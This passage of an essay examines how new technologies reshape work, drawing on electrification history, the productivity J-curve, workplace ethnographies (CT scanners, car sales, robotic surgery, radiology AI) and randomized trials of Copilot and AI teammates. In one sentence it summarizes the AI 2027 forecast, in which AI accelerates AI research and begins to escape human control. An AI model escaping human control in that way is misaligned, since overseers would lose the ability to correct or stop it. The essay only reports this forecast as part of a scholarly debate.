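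These gains did not appear in national figures until the 1920s. David and Wright use total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Separate inventions in a few industries would not have produced such a broad acceleration.

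David and Wright think the main reason for the delay before the 1920s was that owners had no good reason to scrap old factories that still worked. Electricity from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and tried harder to keep workers, just as new factories made it possible to reorganise jobs.

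British experience suggests that the motor alone wasn't enough. Britain electrified its factories later but faster, and by the end of the 1930s had roughly caught up with the United States. Productivity growth in British manufacturing also rose, from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, but this was far short of the American surge. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling, since many more young Americans had finished high school and employers took this as a sign that they could learn new routines.

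### General-purpose technologies and the productivity J-curve

Economists call the electric motor, or electric power as a whole, a general-purpose technology. Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* gives the three usual criteria, which go back to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. People can use the technology in many parts of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts its users to make further inventions. The motor meets the third criterion because manufacturers had to invent factories suited to it.

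A technology can become infrastructure without being a general-purpose technology. The snowmobile was far too specialised to be one, yet herders in Utsjoki came to depend on it. Economists use the concept to explain where growth comes from, but it is of little help in understanding who can still manage without the technology.

If users have to invent new ways of working first, the gains should come late, and productivity may even appear to fall. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. It buys an AI system, and ten of them spend the next two years only rewriting procedures, tidying records and training colleagues.

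| Year | Workers on ordinary work | Workers on redesign | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

In the first two years, statisticians count all 100 workers but only 90 units, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. The other ten workers are developing a new way of working, which the output figures leave out because nobody sells it. If their work is worth ten units a year, productivity hasn't changed. In year 3 everyone returns to ordinary work, and the firm produces 15 more units than it did before year 1. At that rate, it takes 16 months to make up the 20 units it lost. Recorded productivity rises by 28% in year 3, which overstates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on two years of investment that the statisticians never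 counted.

The J-curve is a good reason not to write off a technology after a few disappointing years, but it can also be used to excuse a technology that doesn't work. A firm that spent two years reorganising around useless software would have the same figures for years 1 and 2 as a firm whose software later raised its output. Output data alone would not distinguish the two until year 3, although someone who visited them might be able to tell. Slow growth also has other possible causes. David and Wright list several that appear in economists' models, including obsolete skills and equipment, poor measurement of new goods, and users who wait for the technology to become cheaper and less risky.

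### Doubts about revolutions and long waves

Some historians think the idea of a general-purpose technology oversimplifies the past. By 1999 economists had applied the term to waterwheels, railways, lasers, the factory system and mass production, and David and Wright remarked that history "may not have been long enough" for so many separate revolutions. Nuvolari doubts that the concept fits even steam well, though steam is the standard early example. Steam engines made up less than 3% of the value of Britain's plant, machinery and equipment in 1800, 11% in 1870 and 13% in 1907. As late as 1870, mining, textiles and metal manufacture used 88% of the steam power in industry. Engineers in different industries also improved their engines in different ways, and often couldn't transfer an improvement from one industry to another. Steam was therefore several technologies, and there is no single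 date by which its effects should have appeared.

Nuvolari has a similar objection to long waves, the theory that clusters of inventions cause economic upswings and downswings of about 50 years. The technologies that supposedly drive the waves take much longer to develop and spread, in some cases more than a century. Nuvolari still refers to a first, second and third industrial revolution, but uses these labels for slow, overlapping changes in groups of technologies that stimulate each other. On this view, the "fourth industrial revolution" that Klaus Schwab announced in 2016 was only a further stage of the computer revolution. Nuvolari wrote before generative AI, so this argument can't settle whether AI is a new technical base, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it is.

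The rise of the factory also suggests that work can be reorganised before the machinery changes. Nuvolari discusses the economist Stephen Marglin's evidence that wool spinning, and the weaving of cotton and wool, moved into factories while workers still used the same spinning jennies and handlooms as in their cottages. Employers wanted closer supervision, and new machinery gave factories a technical advantage only later. A company that reorganises its offices "because of AI" may likewise have had other reasons, and a researcher who assumes that the software caused the change could be reversing cause and effect.

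### How writers on AI use the past

In the best-known recent comparison, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same class as electricity and computers. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes their disagreement with *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. In that forecast, companies use AI to speed up AI research, and within a few years AI is more intelligent than people and begins to escape human control.

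Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models don't remove obstacles outside the models. Organisations have to change their procedures, which takes time however good the software is. Much of air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. A technology that is "normal" in their sense can still be harmful and have large effects. They point out that cars and social media had large social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, because the effects came from how people and the technology interacted.

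Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, who is otherwise sympathetic, objects that it implies AI will behave in ways people already understand from earlier technologies. The journalist Ezra Klein worries about children who have constant access to AI from an early age, and is surprised by how quickly people have come to treat its presence as normal. Ben Recht rejects both "snake oil" and "normal technology" as ridiculous extremes. These objections concern the kind of effects to expect more than their timing, so someone could accept all of them and still think organisations will change slowly.

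Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made a different comparison in 2025, describing large AI models as cultural and social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies. A market condenses what millions of people know about their own needs and costs into prices, while a bureaucracy condenses people's circumstances into categories on a form. Both let people coordinate on a huge scale, and both discard detail. A language model does something similar with written culture. If a benefits office starts to read AI summaries instead of applicants' letters, the important question is which circumstances the summaries leave out, as it once was with forms.

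William Cullerne Bown thinks language models are cultural technologies but not social ones, because a market produces a single number and an election produces a winner, while a language model has no such single result. Farrell answers that bureaucratic categories also serve many purposes, which seems right. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the company that supplies a model can alter or withdraw it, and nobody can do that to the price system.

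Farrell also has a more political explanation of why technologies take so long to change work. Reorganising work creates winners and losers, and on this view the delay comes partly from their fight over who benefits, which better software or more training wouldn't end. Herding in Utsjoki may have changed so fast partly because the richest and most influential herders were the first to want snowmobiles.

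### How far the comparison holds

Snowmobiles and electric motors are famous cases because they turned out to matter. Hall's *The "Iron Dog" in Northern Alaska* notes that Inuit communities there had accepted other Western products, such as the rifle, which had wide effects on their culture, and the pop-top beer can, which had very few. Products like the beer can don't get long histories of their social consequences, so a reader of the literature on technological change will overestimate how often a new product changes a way of life. Famous cases can show how such a change happens once it is under way, but not how likely AI is to cause one. To estimate that, historians would need a list of technologies that looked promising at the time, including failures such as the Worm Community System and near-misses such as the snowmobile in Russia.

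The comparison with electrification also depends on when AI is taken to have begun. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it is still at the stage electrification had reached when factory owners were bolting motors to old shafts. If it is a late stage of digitisation, which began in the middle of the twentieth century, patience about productivity gains is harder to justify. A writer can make almost any productivity figure look normal by choosing the right starting date. David and Wright, who had more reason than most to like the comparison between dynamos and computers, warned against "blind faith in historical repetition". They thought the history of electrification showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity was certain.

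AI has spread and improved faster than many forecasters expected. This is evidence against expecting the models to improve at the pace of the electric motor. It is weaker evidence about how quickly people will reorganise around AI, because they can adopt a technology long before they rearrange anything around it. A quarter of factory drive capacity was already electric in 1909, ten years before the surge in productivity began.

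Such changes have not always been slow. A herder could buy one snowmobile, use it on the same hills and see the result within a winter, while a factory owner had to wait until it paid to put up a new building. Generative AI resembles both cases. A worker can start using a chatbot immediately, without asking anyone, but a company that wants to change who approves what must deal with old software, contracts and several departments. Personal habits may well change about as quickly as they did with the snowmobile, while organisations take considerably longer.

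### If the technology can redesign the work

The best reason to distrust all these comparisons is that AI agents can do some of the planning, which motors could not. People had to work out how to use motors in factories, and much of the delay came from that. An agent can go through a company's records to see where cases get stuck, propose a new sequence of steps, write the software that connects them and test the result on past cases. In the J-curve example, agents might do most of what the ten workers did, and the dip would then be shallow and last only weeks. This is most likely in software development, where agents already work with the engineers' own tools and no building has to be altered.

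This is a serious objection, and it probably rules out using the 40 years of factory electrification as a forecast. But designing the new arrangement took only part of that time. Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive by about 1904, and most observers already expected it to take over for nearly all large tools. Factories did not switch on a large scale until the 1920s, when investment was strong and labour was expensive. A better plan would not have made it profitable to scrap a sound building in 1905. One shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

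Agents might also speed up adoption if they can copy a working arrangement from one company to the next. Britain electrified quickly in part because it could take over a developed technology without repeating America's mistakes, and every company after the first would be in the same position. But Britain did not get American productivity growth along with American methods. David and Wright's explanation involves schools, managers and employment practices, which a company can't simply put in place.

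Some of the remaining work is making decisions that other people have to accept. An agent can draft a plan to close a department, but a manager still has to answer for it, and the staff may resist. Regulators may want a named person to be responsible for a diagnosis or a loan. If companies widely handed more of these decisions to agents too, the historical comparison would lose most of its remaining force. For now, it seems safer to expect agents to greatly shorten the technical part of a reorganisation and to shorten the bargaining much less.

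A faster change would not necessarily be easier. Kaldoaivi's herders needed no outside planners and worked out their new methods in three or four years. The poorer herders had to find the money for a snowmobile, or another way to make a living, in the same few years.

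## What researchers saw inside workplaces

Historians can find out when herders bought snowmobiles or when factories took down their shafts, but old records rarely show who started asking whom for advice in the first few weeks afterward. To learn that, a researcher has to observe a workplace in person, usually for months, a method sociologists call ethnography. Barley developed his theory of roles this way, and later researchers have used the method to study surgical robots, rating systems and AI models.

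### One kind of machine in two hospitals

In the best-known of these studies, published in 1986, Barley followed the arrival of CT scanners at two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban. The scanners combine X-rays with a computer to produce cross-sectional images of the body. He began observing months before they arrived, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations, and stayed for almost nine months after they came into use. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell in detail what he saw in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*.

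With ordinary X-rays, the two main groups of staff in a radiology department hardly needed to talk. Technologists took a standard set of pictures, and radiologists, who are doctors, interpreted them. But CT had few standard procedures, and technologists could not produce useful scans without understanding something of what the images showed.

Suburban began with one radiologist and four technologists. The radiologist and two of the technologists had used CT before. The radiologist told the technologists what he wanted and often why, sometimes in long conversations about disease. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began to take turns in the unit. The technologists knew more about the images than these radiologists. They corrected the radiologists' mistakes while trying not to look as if they were teaching, and the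 radiologists sometimes had to ask them whether a scan showed disease. Both sides found this uncomfortable, and the radiologists began to blame the technologists for faults in the machine. Eventually the radiologists retreated to their office, and the technologists ran the scanner largely on their own.

At Urban, two radiologists who knew CT started out with eight technologists who did not. The radiologists gave orders, usually without reasons, sometimes contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The technologists could see no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next, and the radiologists concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn. After four weeks the radiologists stayed away from the scanner to make the technologists more independent. The technologists followed them to their office with questions and got derisive answers, so after another two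 weeks the radiologists came back.

On day 105, Urban moved out the four technologists whom the doctors thought least competent, and radiologists new to CT began to take turns in the unit. Relations improved. Doctors and technologists asked each other for help, although the doctors stayed in the room and kept more of their traditional authority than at Suburban. The arrival of inexperienced radiologists had therefore brought the two occupations together at Urban, whereas it had driven them apart at Suburban, a difference nobody could have predicted from a list of the scanner's tasks.

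### Why the hospitals diverged

Black and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical model. It separates operating knowledge, the ability to run the scanner, from diagnostic knowledge, the ability to interpret the images. Doctors and technologists each have some of both.

At Urban, the model's doctors start out knowing 50% of the operating procedures and its technologists 10%. The doctors leave that 10% to the technologists and do the procedures that only doctors know, which are half of the remaining 90%, or 45% of the total. Neither group knows the last 45%, and most of it goes to the doctors because they know more. How fast a group learns depends on the gap between the share of procedures it carries out and the share it already knows. The technologists carry out little more than the 10% they know, so they learn almost nothing, while the doctors learn fast and pull further ahead.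 At Suburban, the technologists start out knowing 30%, so they get a larger share of the unfamiliar procedures and keep learning.

Diagnostic knowledge explains the later split at Suburban. In the model, technologists pick up some of it whenever a doctor is present during a scan. If they learn things about the images that the doctors don't know, the doctors risk having to ask them, and having to ask even a few times makes the doctors stay away. After that, both groups learn less. By the time the inexperienced doctors arrived at Suburban, its technologists had spent three weeks listening to an expert's explanations. Urban's had spent 15 weeks mostly taking orders, so the new doctors there ran little risk of having to ask them for help.

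Black and colleagues then ran the model from other starting points. The table shows how much useful knowledge each simulated department had after nine months, as a percentage of the maximum. Useful knowledge here means the technologists' ability to run the scanner and the doctors' ability to interpret its images.

| | Technologists start with low expertise | Technologists start with medium expertise | Technologists start with high expertise |
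|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors start with low expertise** | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| **Doctors start with medium expertise** | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| **Doctors start with high expertise** | 55% | 81% | 96% |

A department where everyone starts out knowing little about the scanner eventually gains nearly all the useful knowledge, while one that pairs expert doctors with novice technologists gains only a little over half. If the same holds outside hospitals, a company that trains only its managers, or only its junior staff, on a new AI system may be making a mistake.

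The model is a plausible account of the two hospitals, but its fit with Barley's observations is not independent evidence for it, because Black and colleagues built it to reproduce those observations and inferred the starting values from his descriptions. It also leaves out courses, conferences and anything technologists taught one another. Barley's data did not cover the quality of the diagnoses, so we don't know which hospital's arrangement was better for patients.

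### Selling a car by telephone

In *Why the Internet Makes Buying a Car Less Loathsome*, Barley (2015) concedes that his sequence from device to tasks to relationships fits the internet less well than it fits a CT scanner, which, unlike the internet, arrives on a particular day and stands in one room. He looked instead at how a typical meeting between a seller and a customer unfolds, and whether that differs when the internet is involved.

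His research team spent 18 months in 2006 and 2007 at two car dealerships in Northern California, one selling Chevrolets and the other Toyotas. They set out to compare the sales cultures of the two makes and found no important difference. But they noticed that sales went differently when they began online rather than on the showroom floor.

On the floor, a salesman steered the customer towards a car, offered a test drive and discussed the price last, working down from the sticker price. While they haggled, he might leave the customer alone for five or ten minutes, or hand them without explanation to a colleague who pushed harder. An internet sale usually began when a customer asked for a quote through a website. The salesman phoned, worked up from what the dealer had paid for the car, and only then invited the customer to see it. The team recorded 61 encounters on the floor and 23 that began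 online.

| What happened during the encounter | Floor | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Salesman created a sense of urgency or scarcity | 23% | 9% |
| Salesman dismissed or ignored a customer's comment | 23% | 0% |
| Salesman handed the customer over to a colleague | 16% | 0% |
| Customer disparaged car dealers or manufacturers | 25% | 0% |
| Customer used another dealer's quote to bargain | 16% | 30% |
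| At least one awkward moment, such as a long silence or an accusation | 43% | 22% |

Neither side used the internet while they talked. The encounter changed because it started by telephone. The salesman had no car to show and no colleague to bring in, and the customer could hang up. Both also had fairly accurate figures for the dealer's costs. A salesman who didn't offer a reasonable price early on would therefore probably lose the customer to a competitor.

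Better-informed customers can't be the whole explanation, because many people on the floor had also researched cars online. But customers who hate haggling may have been more likely to choose an internet sale, which may explain some of the calm. The best evidence against that explanation is three occasions when internet salesmen sold on the floor. They named the dealer's cost and their markup at the start, and nobody applied pressure or became awkward. When a customer tried to get the same treatment from a floor salesman, the salesman grew angry and eventually walked away. Barley infers that the party with the advantage may find it easier to change how a meeting goes.

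These sales also show that the dealers could have sold cars this way without the internet. A way of working that begins with a technology may continue without it, so switching off the software would not necessarily bring back the old way.

### Trainees who lost their practice

At Urban, technologists stopped learning because doctors took over the controls. Matt Beane found something similar in operating theatres, with more serious consequences. His *Shadow Learning* (2019) draws on two years of observation at five hospitals and interviews at 13 more to compare robotic surgery with traditional open surgery. The observation covered 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total (Beane 2022, *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*).

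In open surgery, trainees learned well by doing gradually more of the operation. A surgeon who uses a robot guides the instruments from a console across the room, which leaves the trainee with much less to do. Trainees sometimes got only five or ten minutes at the controls, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. UC Santa Barbara quotes Beane's estimate that they get "ten to twenty times less practice". As a result, some newly qualified surgeons had limited competence with the robot. Those who did become competent had resorted to ways of learning that their institutions did not approve, according to Barley and Orlikowski's summary of the study in *Technologies change, the charge remains the same* (2023).

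The robot did not replace the surgeon or, formally, the trainee. But hospitals lost the hands-on training that every open operation had provided, and counts of operations or staff would not have shown that loss. The robot's design did not make this inevitable. Some systems have two consoles, so a surgeon and a trainee could share control, but Beane never saw them do so.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied novice support workers who seem to have learned from their software, though they still handled every conversation themselves. Surgical trainees, by contrast, mostly watched. When a company introduces AI, how much beginners learn may depend more on whether they still get to do the work than on how capable the software is.

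People with power can also deprive themselves of practice. Suburban's radiologists chose to stay in their office, which kept them from learning to read the new images as well as they might have. Managers who leave AI to younger staff to avoid looking ignorant seem likely to run the same risk.

### When the software disagrees with an expert

By 2019, CT scanners were so ordinary that a hospital could buy AI as an add-on to them. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months in a large American teaching hospital where radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose lung and breast cancer and assess children's bone age. They observed for more than 500 hours, studied 40 radiologists and documented over 1,000 diagnoses.

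All three tools used neural networks and had high reported performance, but none explained its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the software's result. In all three departments, the result often differed from their opinion, which left them less certain than before.

Only the lung specialists regularly took the software's results into account. They were looking for nodules, small growths that appear as white circles among hundreds of similar circles that are normal tissue or bone. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring layers, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One doctor checked three unexpected marks this way, accepted two and rejected the third. In the other two departments, radiologists mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

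Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra checking, in which doctors related the software's result to their own reasoning. Attitudes to AI were similar throughout the hospital, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so neither attitude nor seniority explains it. The researchers also found that the types of image differed in how much further analysis they allowed. A doctor can go through a CT scan layer by layer but can't do this with an ordinary X-ray, which is a flat picture.

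The checking took time, and these radiologists were already overstretched. So the department that used AI the most had extra work because of it. If the hospital had judged the tools by minutes saved, it might have preferred the departments where doctors glanced at the result and moved on. In those departments, the effect of AI was closer to no real change than to substitution or infrastructure.

The lung specialists felt more confident after checking, but that doesn't show they were more accurate. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The careful checking that Lebovitz and colleagues describe might correct this, or it might just give doctors better reasons for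 keeping their first opinion.

Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent almost two years following the development of an AI hiring tool meant to take experts "out the loop", as Barley and Orlikowski recount. The developers could not do without the experts. After several rounds of development, they and their clients had learned enough from each other to produce a workable tool, which supported hiring decisions instead of automating them. The organisation's established way of doing things also changed. A shorter study, at either the start or the end, might have missed the shift from replacing experts to supporting hiring decisions.

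### People who never used the technology

The floor salesmen at the two dealerships never handled internet sales. One called his internet colleagues the "give away guys", and others said that selling was no longer fun because customers now knew too much about dealers' costs. Internet sales made up half of all sales at the Toyota dealership and a quarter at the Chevrolet one, and the top earner on the weekly list was nearly always an internet salesman. The dealers kept the internet staff out of sight so that customers haggling over the sticker price would not overhear others being offered a small markup on cost.

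Beth Bechky's study of forensic science, which Barley and Orlikowski include in their selection, shows that such effects can cross from one occupation to another. A 2009 National Academy of Sciences report argued that every forensic science should try to match the rigour of DNA analysis. Forensic specialists who did not use DNA analysis now had to defend their methods or change them, because others judged them by its standard even though it had taken over none of their tasks. AI could affect a profession in the same way, for example if clients began to ask why a person's advice was slower, or less thoroughly documented, than a model's.

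Hatim Rahman studied freelancers on an online labour platform, which he had to join as both a worker and an employer to meet the people involved. The freelancers had no control over the platform's rating system, and could not work out how the platform evaluated them or what it showed to clients. An employee who gets a poor appraisal can at least ask a manager for the reasons and argue. The platform took over the appraisal without giving freelancers that opportunity. Barley and Orlikowski pair the study with one of eBay sellers, and conclude that both platforms shifted power towards buyers.

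In each case, researchers who studied only users would have missed part of what happened or heard mainly from people who had benefited.

### Generative AI and the growing job

Ye and Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months at an American technology company whose roughly 200 employees had broad access to generative AI. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they visited two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed employees in engineering, product, design and operations.

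Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that the researchers had started without a hypothesis about whether AI reduces work. They found that AI added to work in three ways. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the natural breaks in the day began to disappear. They also worked on several things at once. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' examples, including employees who wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, and others who ran several agents in parallel.

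Employees often took on this extra work without being asked. Ye thinks that success raised expectations. An employee who can do more does more, colleagues get used to it, and the extra effort becomes normal. People described working with AI as exciting in the moment, but some, when they thought about their work as a whole, said they felt busier and less able to switch off. A survey could easily pick up only one of these feelings, depending on its wording.

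This is good evidence that generative AI can change the boundaries of a job. If a designer starts writing code, for example, the engineers who used to write it may now have to check it. It is less clear whether the change does lasting harm. Ye warns that constant switching can impair judgment and increase errors, but Counts's interview includes no measurements of either. The research was still in progress, a technology company is likely to have keen users, and employees had to recall their work before AI. Ye's suggested remedies, such as protected time for concentration and a deliberate pause before major decisions, are also untested.

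Employees who run several AI agents are also harder to observe, because some of the work passes between programs before anyone sees it. An ethnographer sitting beside an engineer would see a request and, some time later, a result. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) studied groups of agents using simulations and records of real AI runs instead of fieldwork. Groups arranged like human teams often did worse than other arrangements, because they lost information when they handed work over and their results took more checking. Groups with a shared record of the task did better. Liu points out that nobody may be able to see how the agents divide up the work unless the system logs it.

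If this is right, managers can't assume that a program called a "reviewer" does for its team what a human reviewer does. A human reviewer might remember that a colleague made the same mistake last month and talk to them about it. An agent could do this only if its instructions, records and tools made it possible.

### Where substitution is a good enough description

Barley gives an example of a large technological change that left roles unchanged. In the 1980s, administrative assistants in university departments typed letters and manuscripts for professors, kept the accounts and filed papers. Professors now type their own documents, spreadsheets have replaced account books, and universities employ fewer assistants. The remaining assistants have new tasks, such as looking after websites, but their relations with professors are roughly the same. This is almost pure substitution, though professors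 took over some of the typing. Barley offers the example as an illustration, not a fieldwork finding, and an assistant might describe the relationship differently.

Ruissalo (2024), in *Transition to Human-AI Work*, followed a less settled case at a large Finnish accounting firm. The firm's accountants had entered the account and tax code for most purchase invoices by hand. A new AI system predicted these values and listed the doubtful ones for an accountant to check. Ruissalo conducted 66 interviews over two years, 22 of them with senior accountants who did not use the system but felt its effects. The firm wanted to free its accountants' time for more productive tasks, and the software took over the typing for most invoices. Ruissalo describes the potential for "gradual, subtle shifts in roles", a much milder change than radiologists and technologists had experienced within a month.

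The accountants' work may be easier to divide. An invoice code is right or wrong, and the person who checks it doesn't need to talk to the person who would have typed it. CT technologists, however, could not produce a good scan without moving into the radiologists' area of work. A plausible rule of thumb is that software will act as a substitute where people already pass finished work to one another, and will disrupt roles where they have to work something out together. The floor salesmen fit this rule too, since haggling over a price takes two people. Nobody has tested the rule, though, and the accountants' roles may have kept changing after the interviews ended.

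### How much a few sites can show

These findings come from only a few workplaces. Barley watched two hospitals and later two dealerships, Lebovitz and colleagues one hospital, and Ye and Ranganathan one company. Researchers can also study only workplaces that give them access. Both dealerships were among the ten best-selling in their region for their make, and Ruissalo looked for a firm that already had plans to use AI. An organisation about to dismiss half its staff would probably not invite a sociologist to watch. Ethnographies may therefore include too few cases in which people lose their jobs, relative to those in which people and machines adapt to each other.

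Selection continues after the fieldwork, when editors choose which studies to collect. Barley and Orlikowski started from 278 abstracts in two journals, read 35 papers in full and chose ten for their collection. One of their criteria was that a technology had contributed to substantial change, so the collection leaves out offices where new software made no difference. This is the same bias as in the famous histories of snowmobiles and electric motors.

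Most of the tools are also old by the standards of AI. American regulators did not allow the radiology tools to keep learning after approval, so the software stayed the same for all ten months. A company that uses generative AI may get a new model several times in the same period. By autumn, workers may have dropped a habit that an ethnographer described in spring, such as checking every line of code an agent writes.

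Watching people work can reveal things that other methods miss. Barley argues that people are mostly unaware of the routines they follow, and that their accounts often differ substantially from what they do. If so, interviews and questionnaires will miss things however many people take part. Records of use can also mislead. All the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed clicked to see the AI results, so a log of clicks would not have distinguished the lung specialists from colleagues who ignored the results.

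Observation can also reveal things that researchers didn't think to ask about. If the team at the car dealerships had done a survey in 2006, they would have asked about Toyota and Chevrolet and found nothing. Barley and Orlikowski make the same point about Beane, who could hardly have learned about trainees' unofficial ways of practising without spending time in hospitals.

Ethnographers also value comparison. Barley thinks that studying one technology in one situation is inadequate, and that researchers should compare before with after, or people who use the technology with people who don't. The CT study did this well because it covered two hospitals and included observation before the scanners came. Beane compared robotic with open surgery, and Lebovitz and colleagues compared three departments in one hospital. Ye and Ranganathan's study is weaker by this standard because everyone at the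 company had access to AI.

Even a single case can refute a general claim, so anyone who says that a given machine has one fixed effect on an organisation has to explain why Suburban and Urban differed. But two hospitals can't show whether most departments came to resemble one or the other. Barley also doesn't claim that his percentages from the car dealerships describe American car sales; he reports them without statistical tests, as a description of what his team saw.

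The reply is therefore convincing about how technologies change work, but it doesn't show how often they do. Other researchers have to count an effect to find out how common it is, and fieldwork can at least help them decide what to count. Before Beane's study, few hospitals would have had a reason to record how many minutes each trainee spends at the controls of a robot, but any of them could start doing so now.

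## What controlled experiments show

An ethnographer who watches work change after a new tool arrives can't be sure the tool caused the change, since the company may also have hired a new manager that month. Experimenters address this problem by choosing at random who gets the tool. At the start, the two groups then differ only by chance in skill, enthusiasm and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If they later differ by more than chance can explain, the cause must be the tool, or at least the offer of it.

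*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how 6,000 pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, got access to Goblins, a website with an AI maths tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A pupil in the middle of a group who gains a quarter of a standard deviation overtakes about a tenth of the group.) But keen pupils may practise more and also do better in tests, with or without Goblins. Assigning access by lottery solves this problem, which also affects studies of programmers' output without random assignment.

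### Habits that one worker can change

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed people through their ordinary working weeks, whereas many early experiments on generative AI timed one person on one task. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 office workers, and half of them, chosen by lottery, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI tool inside Microsoft's programs for email, documents and video meetings. The programs recorded what the workers did, though not what they wrote, for at least four months beforehand and usually for 24 weeks afterwards.

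| Per week | Average before | Effect of a licence | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Working time in stretches of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Documents finished as main author | 0.8 | Under +0.1 | +0.1 |

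The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. "Effect of a licence" is an average over everyone who won the lottery, including the 10% who never opened Copilot. Regular users are people who used it in at least half the weeks. To estimate the effect on them, Dillon and colleagues in essence divided the average effect by the share of workers whom a licence had turned into regular users, which was a little over a third. This assumes a licence did nothing for people who used Copilot less often. They probably saved some time too, so 3.6 hours is likely an overestimate.

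Workers answered about as many email conversations as before, so they did the same correspondence in less time. They used Copilot most in video meetings, yet spent just as long in them. Dillon and colleagues think this is because a worker can decide alone how to handle an inbox, but has to persuade everyone who attends a weekly meeting to shorten it. Consistent with this explanation, people with a licence were slightly more likely to join a meeting late or leave early, which they could do without anyone's agreement.

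Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) suggested another possibility in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, an earlier report on the same trial. If AI makes meetings more useful, people may move more work into them, such as brainstorming, and use up the time they saved. That should have changed the mix of meetings, but the mix barely changed. Workers went to more large meetings only in the first month, probably for Copilot training.

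Regular Copilot users finished documents with several authors about three days sooner, out of an average of twelve, but took as long as before on documents with one author. This looks like the opposite of what the coordination theory predicts. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits, which each person could do alone. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how easily almost any result can be made to fit the distinction after the fact.

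Dillon and colleagues tested directly whether Copilot changes meetings more when more colleagues have it. They split the workers by the share of close coworkers with a licence and found no significant differences between the two halves. However, firms could buy only 300 licences each, and the median worker had one close coworker with Copilot. Even in the half with the higher share, only 37% of coworkers had it on average. The trial therefore shows what happens when a few people in an office have AI, but gives little evidence about an office where everyone does.

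Copilot use depended heavily on the firm. The average treated worker used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. The firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's own earlier habits and 4% for the industry. The lottery took place within firms, so it can't show why the firms differed, but the pattern resembles the one at the two hospitals where the same kind of CT scanner had different results.

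Microsoft was studying its own product, at firms that were eager to try it. The measure of email time may also slightly overstate the time Copilot saves, because it starts when a worker opens an email and would miss time spent reading a summary in a separate chat window. Regular users opened about 21 fewer emails a week.

### A program in place of a colleague

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested collaboration more directly. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals spent a working day on product problems from their own business units, knowing that unit leaders would see the best proposals. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

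People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. The AI also seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Without AI, researchers leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with it both groups' proposals were more balanced. People with AI also reported more positive emotions. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues separated the steps of the work, they found that AI mainly improved the ideas people came up with, and that human judgment remained valuable for choosing among them.

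This is closer to substitution than anything in the Copilot trial, since a program did part of what a colleague would have done. For a proposal written in a day, one person with AI may be able to replace two people without it. But a colleague from the commercial side might also defend the product in a budget meeting six months later, or know which retailer to phone, and a one-day experiment can't measure either contribution.

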